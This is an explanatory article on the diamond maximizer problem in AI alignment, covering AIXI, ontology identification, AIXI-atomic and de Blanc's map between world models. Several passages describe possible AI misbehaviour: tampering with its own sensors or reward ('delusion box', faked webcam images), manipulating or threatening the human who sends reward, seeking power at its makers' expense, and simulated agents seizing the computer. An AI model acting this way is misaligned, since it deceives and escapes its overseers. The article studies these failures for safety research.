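# The diamond maximizer: can an AI be given a goal about a physical thing in the world?

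## What is the diamond maximizer problem, and why diamonds?

The diamond maximizer is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed it in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), a page for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. The task is to describe a program that, run on a powerful enough computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The computer may be far larger than anyone could ever build, but it must be finite and part of the physical world. An exact description of the program would be enough, even if the program were inefficient.

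The problem grew out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) imagined scoring an AI system by how much diamond its surroundings contain after it has acted, and asked how anyone would compute the score. MIRI released this research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014), and Yudkowsky's page followed in April 2015. In July, MIRI (2015) asked a wider audience how they would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make lots of diamond, if it had access to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories.

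Nobody proposes to build such a machine. One that worked would take apart anything containing carbon, including people, and MIRI asked its readers to suppose that this was acceptable. The institute was looking for problems that would remain unsolved even if making AI safe were much easier than it is, and a simple goal with unlimited computing power is about the easiest version of that task. It took computer chess as its model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. No computer can run that program, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, did not work that way. But Shannon's description gave programmers the idea of searching a tree of moves, which they developed into practical chess programs.

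In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for their effects. In MIRI's sketch of how an agent might work, it uses its observations to build a world model, the part of the agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. It uses the model to predict where each available plan would lead, ranks the predicted outcomes, and carries out a plan that leads to a good one. The ranking comes from a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. Every world model also has an ontology, the set of basic things and properties it uses to describe the world. A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, while a chess program's includes pieces and squares but no atoms.

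### Counting diamond

Yudkowsky defined the amount of diamond by counting atoms. A carbon atom is any atom whose nucleus has six protons, whatever the number of neutrons. It qualifies for as long as it has covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that all its carbon atoms spend in that condition. As a formula:

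U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(τ) dτ

Here h is a history of the universe and i runs over every carbon atom in it. bᵢ(τ) equals 1 while atom i has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and 0 otherwise. τ is time as measured by a clock travelling with the atom, which Yudkowsky expressed as a Minkowskian interval. A one-carat diamond weighs a fifth of a gram and holds about 10²² carbon atoms, so it adds roughly 10²² atom-years to the total for each year it lasts. If the same diamond spent ten Earth years on a spaceship flying at 80% of the speed of light, it would add only six years' worth. The agent therefore gains by making diamond early and keeping it safe afterwards.

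An early version of the page had "three" where it now has "four", and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, queried the number in the comments. Each carbon atom has four nearest neighbours in diamond but three in graphite, as the encyclopedia site EncycloReader explains, so a flawless maximizer built to the early wording would have made as much graphite as possible instead of diamond.

Does the corrected definition pick out the right stuff? Some small molecules test it harder than gemstones do.

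| Substance | Carbon atoms | Carbon atoms that count |
|---|---|---|
| Adamantane | 10 | 0 |
| Triamantane | 18 | 1 |
| Neopentane | 5 | 1 |
| Lonsdaleite | any number | all except at surfaces and flaws |
| Diamond | any number | all except at surfaces and flaws |

Adamantane is the smallest cage that one could cut from a diamond crystal, with hydrogen atoms capping the cut bonds. Each of its ten carbons is bonded to at least one hydrogen, so none has four carbon neighbours and the molecule scores zero. Triamantane, which is three such cages fused together, has one carbon that qualifies. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature, not a diamond, yet its central carbon is bonded to four others and counts. Lonsdaleite is a relative of diamond in which the same layers of carbon stack in a different order. Every atom inside it has four carbon neighbours, so all of these atoms count.

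The definition therefore excludes the smallest fragments of diamond and includes some of the carbon in neopentane, a gas. Neither error would lead a maximizer to make the wrong thing. Only one carbon in five counts in neopentane, while nearly all of them count in a solid crystal, so an agent with limited carbon would get about five times as much from the crystal. It would also prefer big crystals to dust, because atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours. It would prefer pure crystals to impure ones, because a nitrogen atom in the lattice lowers the count by five: it replaces one carbon and leaves the four around it a carbon neighbour short.

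Lonsdaleite would score the same as diamond, because each of its carbon atoms also has four carbon neighbours. So would a glassy solid with the same bonding but no regular crystal structure, though "diamond" is a strained word for that. The agent would make whichever took the fewest resources to make or lasted longest. Anyone who wants only diamond to count could fix this by adding a clause about crystal structure.

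None of these cases gives the definition a serious unintended maximum, and there is a general reason to doubt that another arrangement of carbon would. Each atom can count only once at a time, so the score for a given stock of carbon over a given period has a ceiling, and ordinary diamond already comes close to it. To do much better, the agent has to find more carbon, make carbon out of other elements, or keep its diamonds for longer, all of which are intended. This argument holds only if "carbon atom" and "bond" mean what a chemist would expect. Yudkowsky left the precise meaning of "bound" and the treatment of quantum systems to the reader. He wrote that any crisp definition would do, provided one could be confident that it had no unforeseen maximum at something people would not see as diamond.

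### What the choice of diamond removes

Much writing on AI alignment starts from the complexity of human values. People care about many things, no short formula captures them all, and an agent that maximizes an incomplete formula may sacrifice whatever was left out. A related worry is that the outcome that scores highest under a rule is often an extreme one that the rule's author never considered. Anyone trying to specify a good future for humanity would face both problems, and if the attempt failed, it would be hard to tell which of them, if either, was the cause.

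Choosing diamond as the goal removes nearly all the complications of human values. The goal fits in a sentence and raises no ethical dispute. Even paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal for an AI, would require decisions about whether bent or plastic ones count and how small a paperclip can be. Yudkowsky concluded that complex values are not the only reason alignment is hard, since the problem stays extremely hard with a value this simple. Complex values could still be a serious difficulty, perhaps the larger one. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page that the problem was a good example but that he doubted it was much easier than what people really care about.

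### What remains in the full problem

The computer in Yudkowsky's problem is a physical object, and most of the remaining difficulties come from that. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of these difficulties, compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy, like the diamond maximizer, acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same material.

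A diamond maximizer has to learn about a world that contains it and whose physical processes carry out its computations, a task that MIRI's researchers call naturalized induction. The usual theory of learning places the learner outside the world, receiving data through a channel that nothing can damage. An agent built on that theory may not know that it can break. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* is named after the example of an agent that would not care if an anvil were about to drop on its head.

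The agent could also rewrite its own program, and it must still be trying to make diamond after each rewrite. Any helpers it builds to work in distant places must have the same goal. If a helper is more intelligent than the agent, the agent cannot predict everything the helper will do, so it needs a more general reason to trust the helper.

The diamond maximizer may also face other agents that can predict it or that run the same program. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda gives the example of an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The copies will make the same move, so they would do best to cooperate, but standard causal reasoning still leads each of them to betray the other. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike, after a puzzle about a being that has already predicted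 your choice, and there is no settled theory of how to decide in them.

Finally, the agent will be uncertain about logic and mathematics as well as about facts. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a later edition of the agenda, describes a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows what it will do. Even a vast computer would have this problem, because it may have to predict other computers as large as itself, including some that are predicting it.

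### The unreflective version

Yudkowsky also set an easier problem, the unreflective diamond maximizer, in which the agent is outside the world, as Alexei is. Its computer has unlimited computing power, one channel for observations and another for actions. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* adds the condition that the agent meets no other agents similar to itself.

These assumptions remove most of the problems on the list. The computer is outside the world, so a falling anvil cannot destroy it and the agent cannot tamper with its own program. Unlimited computing power lets the agent finish every calculation, so it has no uncertainty about logic. It may still build helpers inside the world, but it can simulate any of them completely before switching it on. Newcomblike puzzles do not come up because there are no copies or rivals trying to predict its choices. Christiano suggested a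 halfway version, a world full of computers powerful enough to answer questions about themselves. That would keep the puzzles of self-reference while removing the limits on computing.

Yudkowsky thought that one main difficulty probably remains after all the simplifying. This is ontology identification, the problem of finding, inside an agent's world model, the things that its goal is about, even when the model changes. He offered this as a plausible guess, and no one has proved that no other difficulty remains. Ontology identification remains because the formula for U takes in a history of the universe described in terms of carbon atoms and bonds, while the agent has only predictions from its world model, in whatever terms the model uses. Before the agent can rank those predictions, something has to translate them into counts of carbon atoms. More computing power will run the model faster,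 but it does not supply the translation.

Arbital divides the problem into two parts. The first is an unknown substrate, meaning that people may be wrong about what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may be made of something that no physicist has found. It should be possible to point an AI at carbon without settling that question first, but someone has to specify how. The second is an unknown representation. The programmers know what a diamond is but cannot find what represents it in the agent's model, because the agent built the model itself and its contents carry no labels. The precise definition of diamond doesn't help here, because it describes carbon in the world and the programmers are looking at a data structure.

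## Why is unlimited computing power not enough?

In 2000, fifteen years before Yudkowsky posed the diamond problem, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that has unlimited computing power and maximizes the reward it receives. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. The obvious way to write a diamond maximizer is therefore to take AIXI and make it maximize diamond instead of reward.

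### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it outputs an action aₖ, such as the movement of a robot arm. It gets back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent's life lasts m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fitted the rule for choosing an action into one line, which is easier to read as two:

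w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · w

T is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a stream of observations and rewards. AIXI considers every possible program and discards those whose output conflicts with the observations and rewards it has already received. It then applies Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, by giving each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.

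The second line describes how AIXI plans. For each action it could take now, AIXI uses the surviving programs to work out which observations and rewards might follow, then its best next action after each, and so on to the end of its life. It adds up the rewards along each branch, averages the totals using the weights w, and takes the action with the highest average. The maxima and sums alternate because AIXI will choose each later action after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

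Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. It predicts that the left lever gives a reward of 1 each time and the right lever gives nothing. The longer program predicts that the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives 3. AIXI has two cycles left, and whichever lever it pulls first will reveal which program is correct. Pulling left first has an expected total reward of 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 3) = 2.2. Pulling right first has an expected total reward of 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3) = 2.0. So AIXI pulls left, and if it gets no reward, it discards the shorter program and pulls right.

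No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation. Some programs stop producing predictions partway through, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can filter them out. A computer could only approximate AIXI more and more closely. Arbital avoids this problem with a finite version, AIXI-tl, limited to programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t. The diamond problem allows a finite computer of any size, so l and t can be as large as anyone likes.

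Hutter reports a proof that no other agent earns at least as much reward as AIXI in every environment and more in some. Even a heavily scaled-down approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules at the start. If the diamond problem required only computing power, a small change to AIXI should solve it.

### No place for diamonds

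Only the bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ] in the formula expresses a preference. To get a diamond maximizer, someone would have to replace it with the diamond count U(h). But h is a history of the universe in terms of carbon atoms and bonds, and nothing in the formula supplies one. The formula contains actions, observations, rewards and programs, and only the programs could contain anything about carbon.

A program's weight depends only on how short it is and whether it outputs the right data. One program might simulate a room atom by atom and calculate what light reaches the camera, while another might predict the same pixels using shortcuts that involve no atoms. Hutter remarks that in AIXI any ontology "is implicit in these programs". That is good enough for a reward maximizer, but a programmer who wants to count diamonds needs the ontology to be explicit. They know that the program's output represents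 the webcam signal, but they have no way to interpret the rest of the program.

Arbital gives the extreme case of a program that might predict AIXI's data by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and giving that civilization a motive to predict the data. To extract the amount of diamond in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to find the civilization inside the program, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, it would work only if the civilization had happened to calculate how much diamond there was outside the simulation. No general rule could extract the amount of diamond from both this program and the one that simulates a room.

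Faster hardware doesn't help, because AIXI already runs every program to the end. The problem comes from its design, which assumes a strict boundary between the agent and its environment. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger calls the design Cartesian for this reason.

Wyeth and Hutter have worked out the mathematics for replacing the sum of rewards in the bracket with a much wider range of utility functions. Part of their motive is alignment, since an agent that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its makers' expense, whatever rewards they chose. They would prefer a goal that a user can specify. But their utility functions still assign numbers to histories of interaction, which are sequences of actions and of the signals that come back. Such a function can express "see as many white pixels as possible" but not "make diamond", because the same sequence of signals could come from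 a world full of diamond or from one with none.

Defining a goal by signals does have one advantage. As de Blanc (2011) observed, the set of possible signals stays the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. AIXI therefore never has to reinterpret its goal, but only because that goal is not about the world.

### Why rewarding pictures of diamonds yields pictures

A programmer might accept this limit and reward AIXI for a signal that usually goes with diamonds, such as its webcam showing one. According to Arbital, AIXI would then build a helper to take over the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. This could happen even in the unreflective version of the problem, where the computer is outside the world, because the camera has to be inside the world to see anything.

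Webcam images would be a poor measure of how much diamond exists even if AIXI never faked them. A webcam delivers a limited number of bits per second, so some stream of images gets the highest possible score. Once AIXI can keep that stream going, making more diamond doesn't raise its score. A single diamond in front of the lens, or a good photograph of one, scores as well as a galaxy full of diamonds. AIXI would then put its remaining effort into protecting the camera.

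Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of failure with what they called a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs as it likes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for agents that maximize reward. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that such a box exists, and let the highest possible reward be 1. An agent that uses the box gets 1 if the box exists, so using it is worth at least P. An agent that leaves the box alone gets some average reward r, less than 1, if the box exists. If there is no box, it gets at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is certainly better when

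P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Exploring can bring P as close to 1 as the agent likes, so it will eventually use the box unless honest work earns the maximum. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, and for agents rewarded for correct predictions. Hibbard cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs. *AIXIjs* (2017), software for experimenting with agents like AIXI, includes a small demonstration. On one special square of a grid, an agent can change its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by ordinary play.

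Hutter considered whether AIXI would hack its own reward, which he compared to taking drugs. He answered "likely no", because the habit would lead to death and so to little reward in the long run. That gives AIXI a reason not to neglect itself, but faking a picture needn't be dangerous, and if it were, a good planner would deal with the threat and then go on faking. Having a person inspect the diamonds and send the reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent might manipulate or threaten that person, a possibility Hutter includes in his own list of questions about AIXI.

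Hibbard's remedy was to have the agent first infer a model of the world and then calculate utility from that model instead of from its observations. He gave his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. A video of happy dogs would not satisfy someone with that concern, because they would know it was a video.

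This works only if the designer knows something about what the model will contain. Hibbard distinguished three cases. If the environment is fully known, as in chess, the designer can write the model in advance and define utility in its terms. If nothing is known, a utility function of this kind is impossible. For the physical world, which is in between, Hibbard suggested giving the agent descriptions to match against whatever it learns, which raises the question of how to find a concept inside a learned model. With unlimited computing power, though, a designer might try to treat the physical world like chess and write every possible model in terms of atoms.

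### AIXI-atomic

Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, to show how it would fail. Its imaginary programmers live at about the start of the twentieth century and know about atoms but not atomic nuclei or quantum mechanics. Instead of considering all programs, AIXI-atomic considers only simulations of universes made of classical atoms, which are tiny and indivisible. Every simulation represents an atom as an object with a number for its type (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then easily measure the amount of diamond by counting each type-6 object bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

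The tutorial *ontology identification*, which covers the same thought experiment, allows simulations of up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over as much as 10⁵⁰ light-years. Classical physics makes some badly wrong predictions about everyday things, such as the light from hot objects, so the thought experiment assumes that the simulation rules include whatever corrections are needed to match everything the programmers have observed. It also assumes that each simulated universe contains exactly one giant computer, the agent's own, so that the agent can tell where it is. A fixed rule converts the simulated light falling on the agent's webcam into the data that the agent would receive.

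The agent then works much as AIXI does. It gives each atomic universe a starting probability and revises the probabilities as data arrive. For every action a, it calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(v | data) · D(v, a),

where v runs over the simulated universes, P(v | data) is the current probability of universe v, and D(v, a) is the amount of diamond that v will contain up to some future date if the agent does a. In doing so it assumes that its future self will also learn from new data and also maximize diamond. It takes the action with the highest total. Pictures have no value to it, because the count applies to the simulated world and ignores the image on the webcam. In a universe that really consisted of classical atoms, AIXI-atomic would be a serious candidate for a diamond maximizer.

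In the real universe, though, atoms have nuclei, and their electrons obey quantum mechanics. Sooner or later AIXI-atomic will see the results of experiments that its programmers never did. For example, a radium atom will decay, which no rule for indivisible atoms covers. A human physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic can't, because every hypothesis it can consider is a universe of classical atoms. It has to find the simplest of those that fits the data.

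But a universe of atoms can contain a computer made of atoms, and a computer can simulate a different kind of physics. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis left will therefore probably be an enormous atomic computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The alternatives get worse as data accumulate, even though this hypothesis seems absurd. Suppose that it takes a million bits to describe the computer and its program. A rival hypothesis without the computer might add a special exception to the laws of nature for each puzzling measurement, using ten bits per exception. After 100,000 measurements, the two descriptions are equally long. Every further measurement makes the rival about a thousand times less probable compared with the computer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Different figures would only change how many measurements it takes for the computer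 to become the simpler hypothesis.

The hypothesis that now dominates contains two kinds of atoms. The outer universe has real type-6 objects, some of which may be parts of the giant computer. The computer simulates quantum physics, including simulated protons, electrons and diamonds. Everything people know, including every diamond on Earth, corresponds to the simulation. In the outer universe, these things exist only as patterns in the computer's memory, which the utility function doesn't count. So the agent would expect that turning the Earth into diamond would only change numbers in that memory.

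AIXI-atomic will therefore choose its actions for the sake of diamonds outside the simulation. It isn't obvious how it would behave. If the computer's working parts contained carbon, the agent might prefer whatever calculations left more of those carbon atoms bonded to four others. Its behaviour would look arbitrary to people watching, and it would make diamond only by accident.

### How improbable worlds come to decide

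Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses does not fix the problem. The tutorial considers an agent whose hypotheses include universes with other laws of physics, but whose utility function is still the old one. Given a quantum universe, the function looks for type-6 objects, finds none and returns 0. The agent can work out the correct physics and become almost certain of it, but it still behaves no better than AIXI-atomic, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

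Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.999999 to the quantum universe and 0.000001 to the atomic universe with the giant computer. The agent can build diamond factories or flash a lamp in a peculiar pattern. In the atomic universe, because of some detail in how the giant computer is built, the factories would lead to 100 extra units of outer diamond and the lamp to 500.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Score for factories | Score for lamp |
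|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum universe | 0.999999 | 0 | 0 |
| Atomic universe with giant computer | 0.000001 | 100 | 500 |
| Expected utility | | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The agent flashes the lamp. In the universe that it considers practically certain, the factories would have produced vast amounts of what people call diamond, and the lamp would have produced none. The utility function assigns both outcomes the same value, so the first row adds the same amount to both columns and doesn't affect the choice.

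The result doesn't depend on the score being zero. If ε is the probability of the atomic universe, c is the score that every action gets in the quantum universe, and V(a) is the score of action a in the atomic universe, then

EU(a) = (1 − ε) · c + ε · V(a).

The first term is the same for all actions, and multiplying V(a) by a positive number doesn't change which action ranks highest, so the agent does whatever maximizes V(a), however small ε is. With ε at one in a trillion trillion, the lamp would still beat the factories by five to one. If there were several atomic universes, their relative probabilities would matter, but their total probability would not. Arbital concludes that giving a universe zero probability leads to the same behaviour as giving all its outcomes the same utility.

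The atomic universe dominates the agent's decision, even if it is unlikely, because it is the only place where the agent's actions affect its score. In more familiar puzzles about small probabilities, an unlikely outcome dominates because the stakes are enormous, but here they can be trivial.

Programmers today could prevent this failure by writing the simulations in terms of quantum fields. But the agent would then depend on today's physics being final, and physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century. If quantum fields turn out to consist of something else, a maximizer built on them would have the same problem as AIXI-atomic. The programmers want an agent that responds to new physics by redefining the terms of its goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding but gives no formula for it, even with unlimited computing power.

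A commenter on Arbital's page thought the exercise focused on the wrong method. Everyone agrees that writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to objects in it is a dead end for realistic goals, and the commenter thought this was almost as obvious for diamonds. On this view, the failure of AIXI-atomic reveals little about methods that learn what a word refers to. That seems a fair limit on the example, which shows that one natural method fails even with an exact definition and unlimited computing power, but not that every method does. The commenter still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

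### Searching over machines instead of minds

The approaches so far try to put diamond into the agent's own model. Another approach is to ignore the agent's concepts and judge it only by its results. In 2022 Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar set the diamond problem as an exercise for people applying to train with them in alignment research. One applicant proposed using the unlimited computer to predict how much diamond every possible machine would make, and then building the one that would make the most.

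The plan starts with physicists programming a simulator with the best laws they have, using approximate ones where no exact theory is available. To identify the right universe among all those the laws allow, they supply rough facts, such as that there are between five and ten billion humans in a certain region, and exact readings from reliable sensors scattered around the Earth. The computer simulates billions of years from every starting condition that resembles the universe just after the Big Bang, and discards those whose outcomes conflict with the data. If none survives, the physicists correct their laws or data and try again. If many nearly identical ones survive, the computer averages over them.

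The next step is to choose what to load into a supercomputer with a blank memory. The memory can hold only finitely many patterns of bits, so the simulator can try them all. For each pattern, it calculates what would happen to the universe after someone switched the supercomputer on, and adds up the diamond. The pattern with the highest total goes into the real supercomputer. This resembles Shannon's perfect chess player, except that the simulator chooses only a single move and evaluates the future of the universe instead of the rest of a game.

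One technical obstacle is that the unlimited computer is part of the universe, so a complete simulation would have to include the computer running it, and so on without end. The applicant proposed sealing the unlimited computer and the supercomputer inside a box that lets almost nothing in or out. The simulator treats the box as empty until it opens, and then inserts the machine under test.

The plan avoids the ontology identification problem that arises in AIXI. The physicists wrote the simulator, so they know its format and can count diamonds in it. The winning machine may represent the world in any way, and nobody has to read its model, because the search does not depend on the machine's internals.

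The applicant argued that a machine that wins in an imperfect simulation should also work in reality, because the winner would have to be a general-purpose agent. The machine is smaller than the Earth and must affect things billions of light-years away, so it has no room to store instructions for every place it will reach. It can succeed only by gathering information and making decisions as it goes. Such an agent doesn't depend on the exact position of a distant molecule, so small errors in the simulation shouldn't matter. The computer would test each machine in many slightly altered versions of the universe and average the scores, which further penalizes machines that rely on a coincidence. The applicant expected that counting diamond in only the nearer half of the observable universe would produce much the same winner.

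The applicant guessed, without any calculation, that the plan had about a 30% chance of working if it had no serious problems beyond those already identified. The applicant put the overall chance at no more than 15%, because other serious problems were very likely. The general-agent argument makes the plan more plausible than it first sounds. It gives a reason to expect that the winner will be able to get a high score in the real world, but it doesn't show that a high score means a lot of diamond.

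Whether the search finds a machine that makes real diamond depends on how the simulator identifies diamond. Physicists have not yet unified quantum mechanics and general relativity, so the simulator might have to work at a scale too coarse to show individual bonds. The applicant would then have to recognize diamond by its large-scale properties, or by rules such as "this material under these conditions becomes diamond", and the search would look for whatever machine best satisfied those rules. A memory of one terabyte can hold 2 to the power of 8 trillion different patterns, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. If any arrangement of matter meets the rules more easily than diamond does, some of those patterns will produce it and get the highest scores. The applicant thought that the physicists could make the rules strict enough to count only real diamond. That is plausible for a simulator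 that tracks every bond, but much less so for a coarse one.

The applicant worried most about hostile agents inside the simulations. Some simulated universes will contain intelligent beings, and some of those may guess that they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. They have little opportunity to do so during the search for a machine, because each simulation outputs only a diamond score. A being could raise its universe's score by making diamond, but that is what the search is meant to find. The earlier search for the right universe is more dangerous, because the physicists examine the simulated universes themselves and might see something designed to manipulate them. And if the unlimited computer is a physical object, a program running on it might find a way to take control of it. The applicant suggested stopping as soon as a machine reached perhaps 80% of the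 diamond that is physically possible, in the hope of finding a good machine before a dangerous program turned up, but the dangerous program could still come first.

Incomplete physics causes a further difficulty, even if the diamond count is perfect. The simulator's laws are fixed once the search for a machine begins. A machine that tries to exploit an undiscovered law will do badly in the simulation, where that law doesn't hold, and the search will reject it. The applicant accepted this as a loss of efficiency, since the winner might miss a better way of making diamond, but the loss could be greater. The search ranks machines by what they do in universes that obey the physicists' laws. If the real laws are different, the winner will eventually meet evidence that no simulation contained, and its high score doesn't predict what it will do then. It might carry on making diamond, or behave like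 AIXI-atomic and pursue something that exists only in the old physics.

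## Can the goal be carried over when the agent learns new physics?

When Ernest Rutherford showed in 1911 that atoms have nuclei, people who wanted diamonds still wanted the same stones. Those who considered the question concluded that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with electrons around it. An agent whose goal concerned indivisible carbon atoms would need to make a similar adjustment if it discovered protons and electrons. The common-sense answer is that it should start counting nuclei with six protons as carbon atoms, and treat a bond as a sharing of electrons. This is utility rebinding, and it should leave the agent wanting the same things as before. AIXI-atomic never reached this point because it could not consider a universe of nuclei. An agent that could would still need a rule for translating its goal into the new physics.

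The right answer looks obvious in this case because people know both theories and can see which parts match. A general rule has to work for theories that nobody has thought of yet. Under such a rule, the agent might value whatever behaves as the old atoms did, whatever weighs the same, or whatever causes the same pictures. These rules give the same answer for ordinary gemstones but different answers elsewhere, and the new physics doesn't show which one to use.

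Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, found that ontology identification is also a problem for someone who only wants to define what a good diamond maximizer is. He wanted a way to score any agent on how well it would achieve a goal. Hutter and Shane Legg had already defined such a score for reward, which adds up the reward an agent would collect in every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight. To score agents on diamond instead, an examiner would have to measure the diamond in each environment. But each environment is an arbitrary program, so the examiner would have to find the carbon atoms in it, just as the designer of a diamond-making AIXI would.

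Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expected the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. He called the problem open and cited one preliminary attempt at it.

### De Blanc's map between two models

Peter de Blanc made that attempt in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The later remark on Arbital that nobody had even a candidate formula for rebinding is a little unfair to de Blanc, who had published one, though only for very small worlds.

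His agent's utility function is written in terms of an old model, O₀, but the agent now has a new model, O₁, that it thinks is more accurate. Both are finite-state models, which list every state the world could be in. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to another state, and the agent observes something. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has the same sensors and available actions in both models.

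The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it can match one new state partly to one old state and partly to another. The agent then values a new state s at

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, s) · U₀(r),

where r runs over the old states and φ(r, s) is the probability that φ assigns to r. If φ matches s half to a state worth 10 and half to a state worth 0, then s is worth 5.

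To choose φ, de Blanc ignored the names of the states and compared only the structure of the models. Both describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other, and φ should match them as closely as their structures allow. He added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent can take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations. The method picks the maps that minimize

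Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over starting states. For one state, with true probabilities p and approximate ones q, it is Σ p · ln(p/q). It is zero when the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to what really happens. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms for observations, which makes the tables the wrong size to compare. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

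### The corridor that was longer than expected

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while every other location is worth 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

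He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. Different runs got stuck at different answers. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

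Each column shows how φ translates one new location. φ matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new middle location has no counterpart, so φ splits it almost equally between the two old inner locations. Because only old location 4 had any value, the bottom row is also the new utility function, with 1 for the fifth location and 0 for the rest. The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as de Blanc thought it should. He thought stopping one step short of the end might also be defensible, at a stretch.

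If the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3 instead, its new goal would be the third row. New location 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle about half that, so the agent would go to location 4.

Even the best maps translate some predictions badly. For example, a step right from the new middle location always leads to new location 4, but translating this prediction through the old model and back gives location 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. This error adds ln(1/0.36), or about 1.0, to the total that the method minimizes. No choice of maps could remove all such errors, because four states can't distinguish five locations. The agent still ends up with a sensible goal, because the errors are in the middle of the corridor and everything it cares about is at the end.

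### What the method would need for diamond

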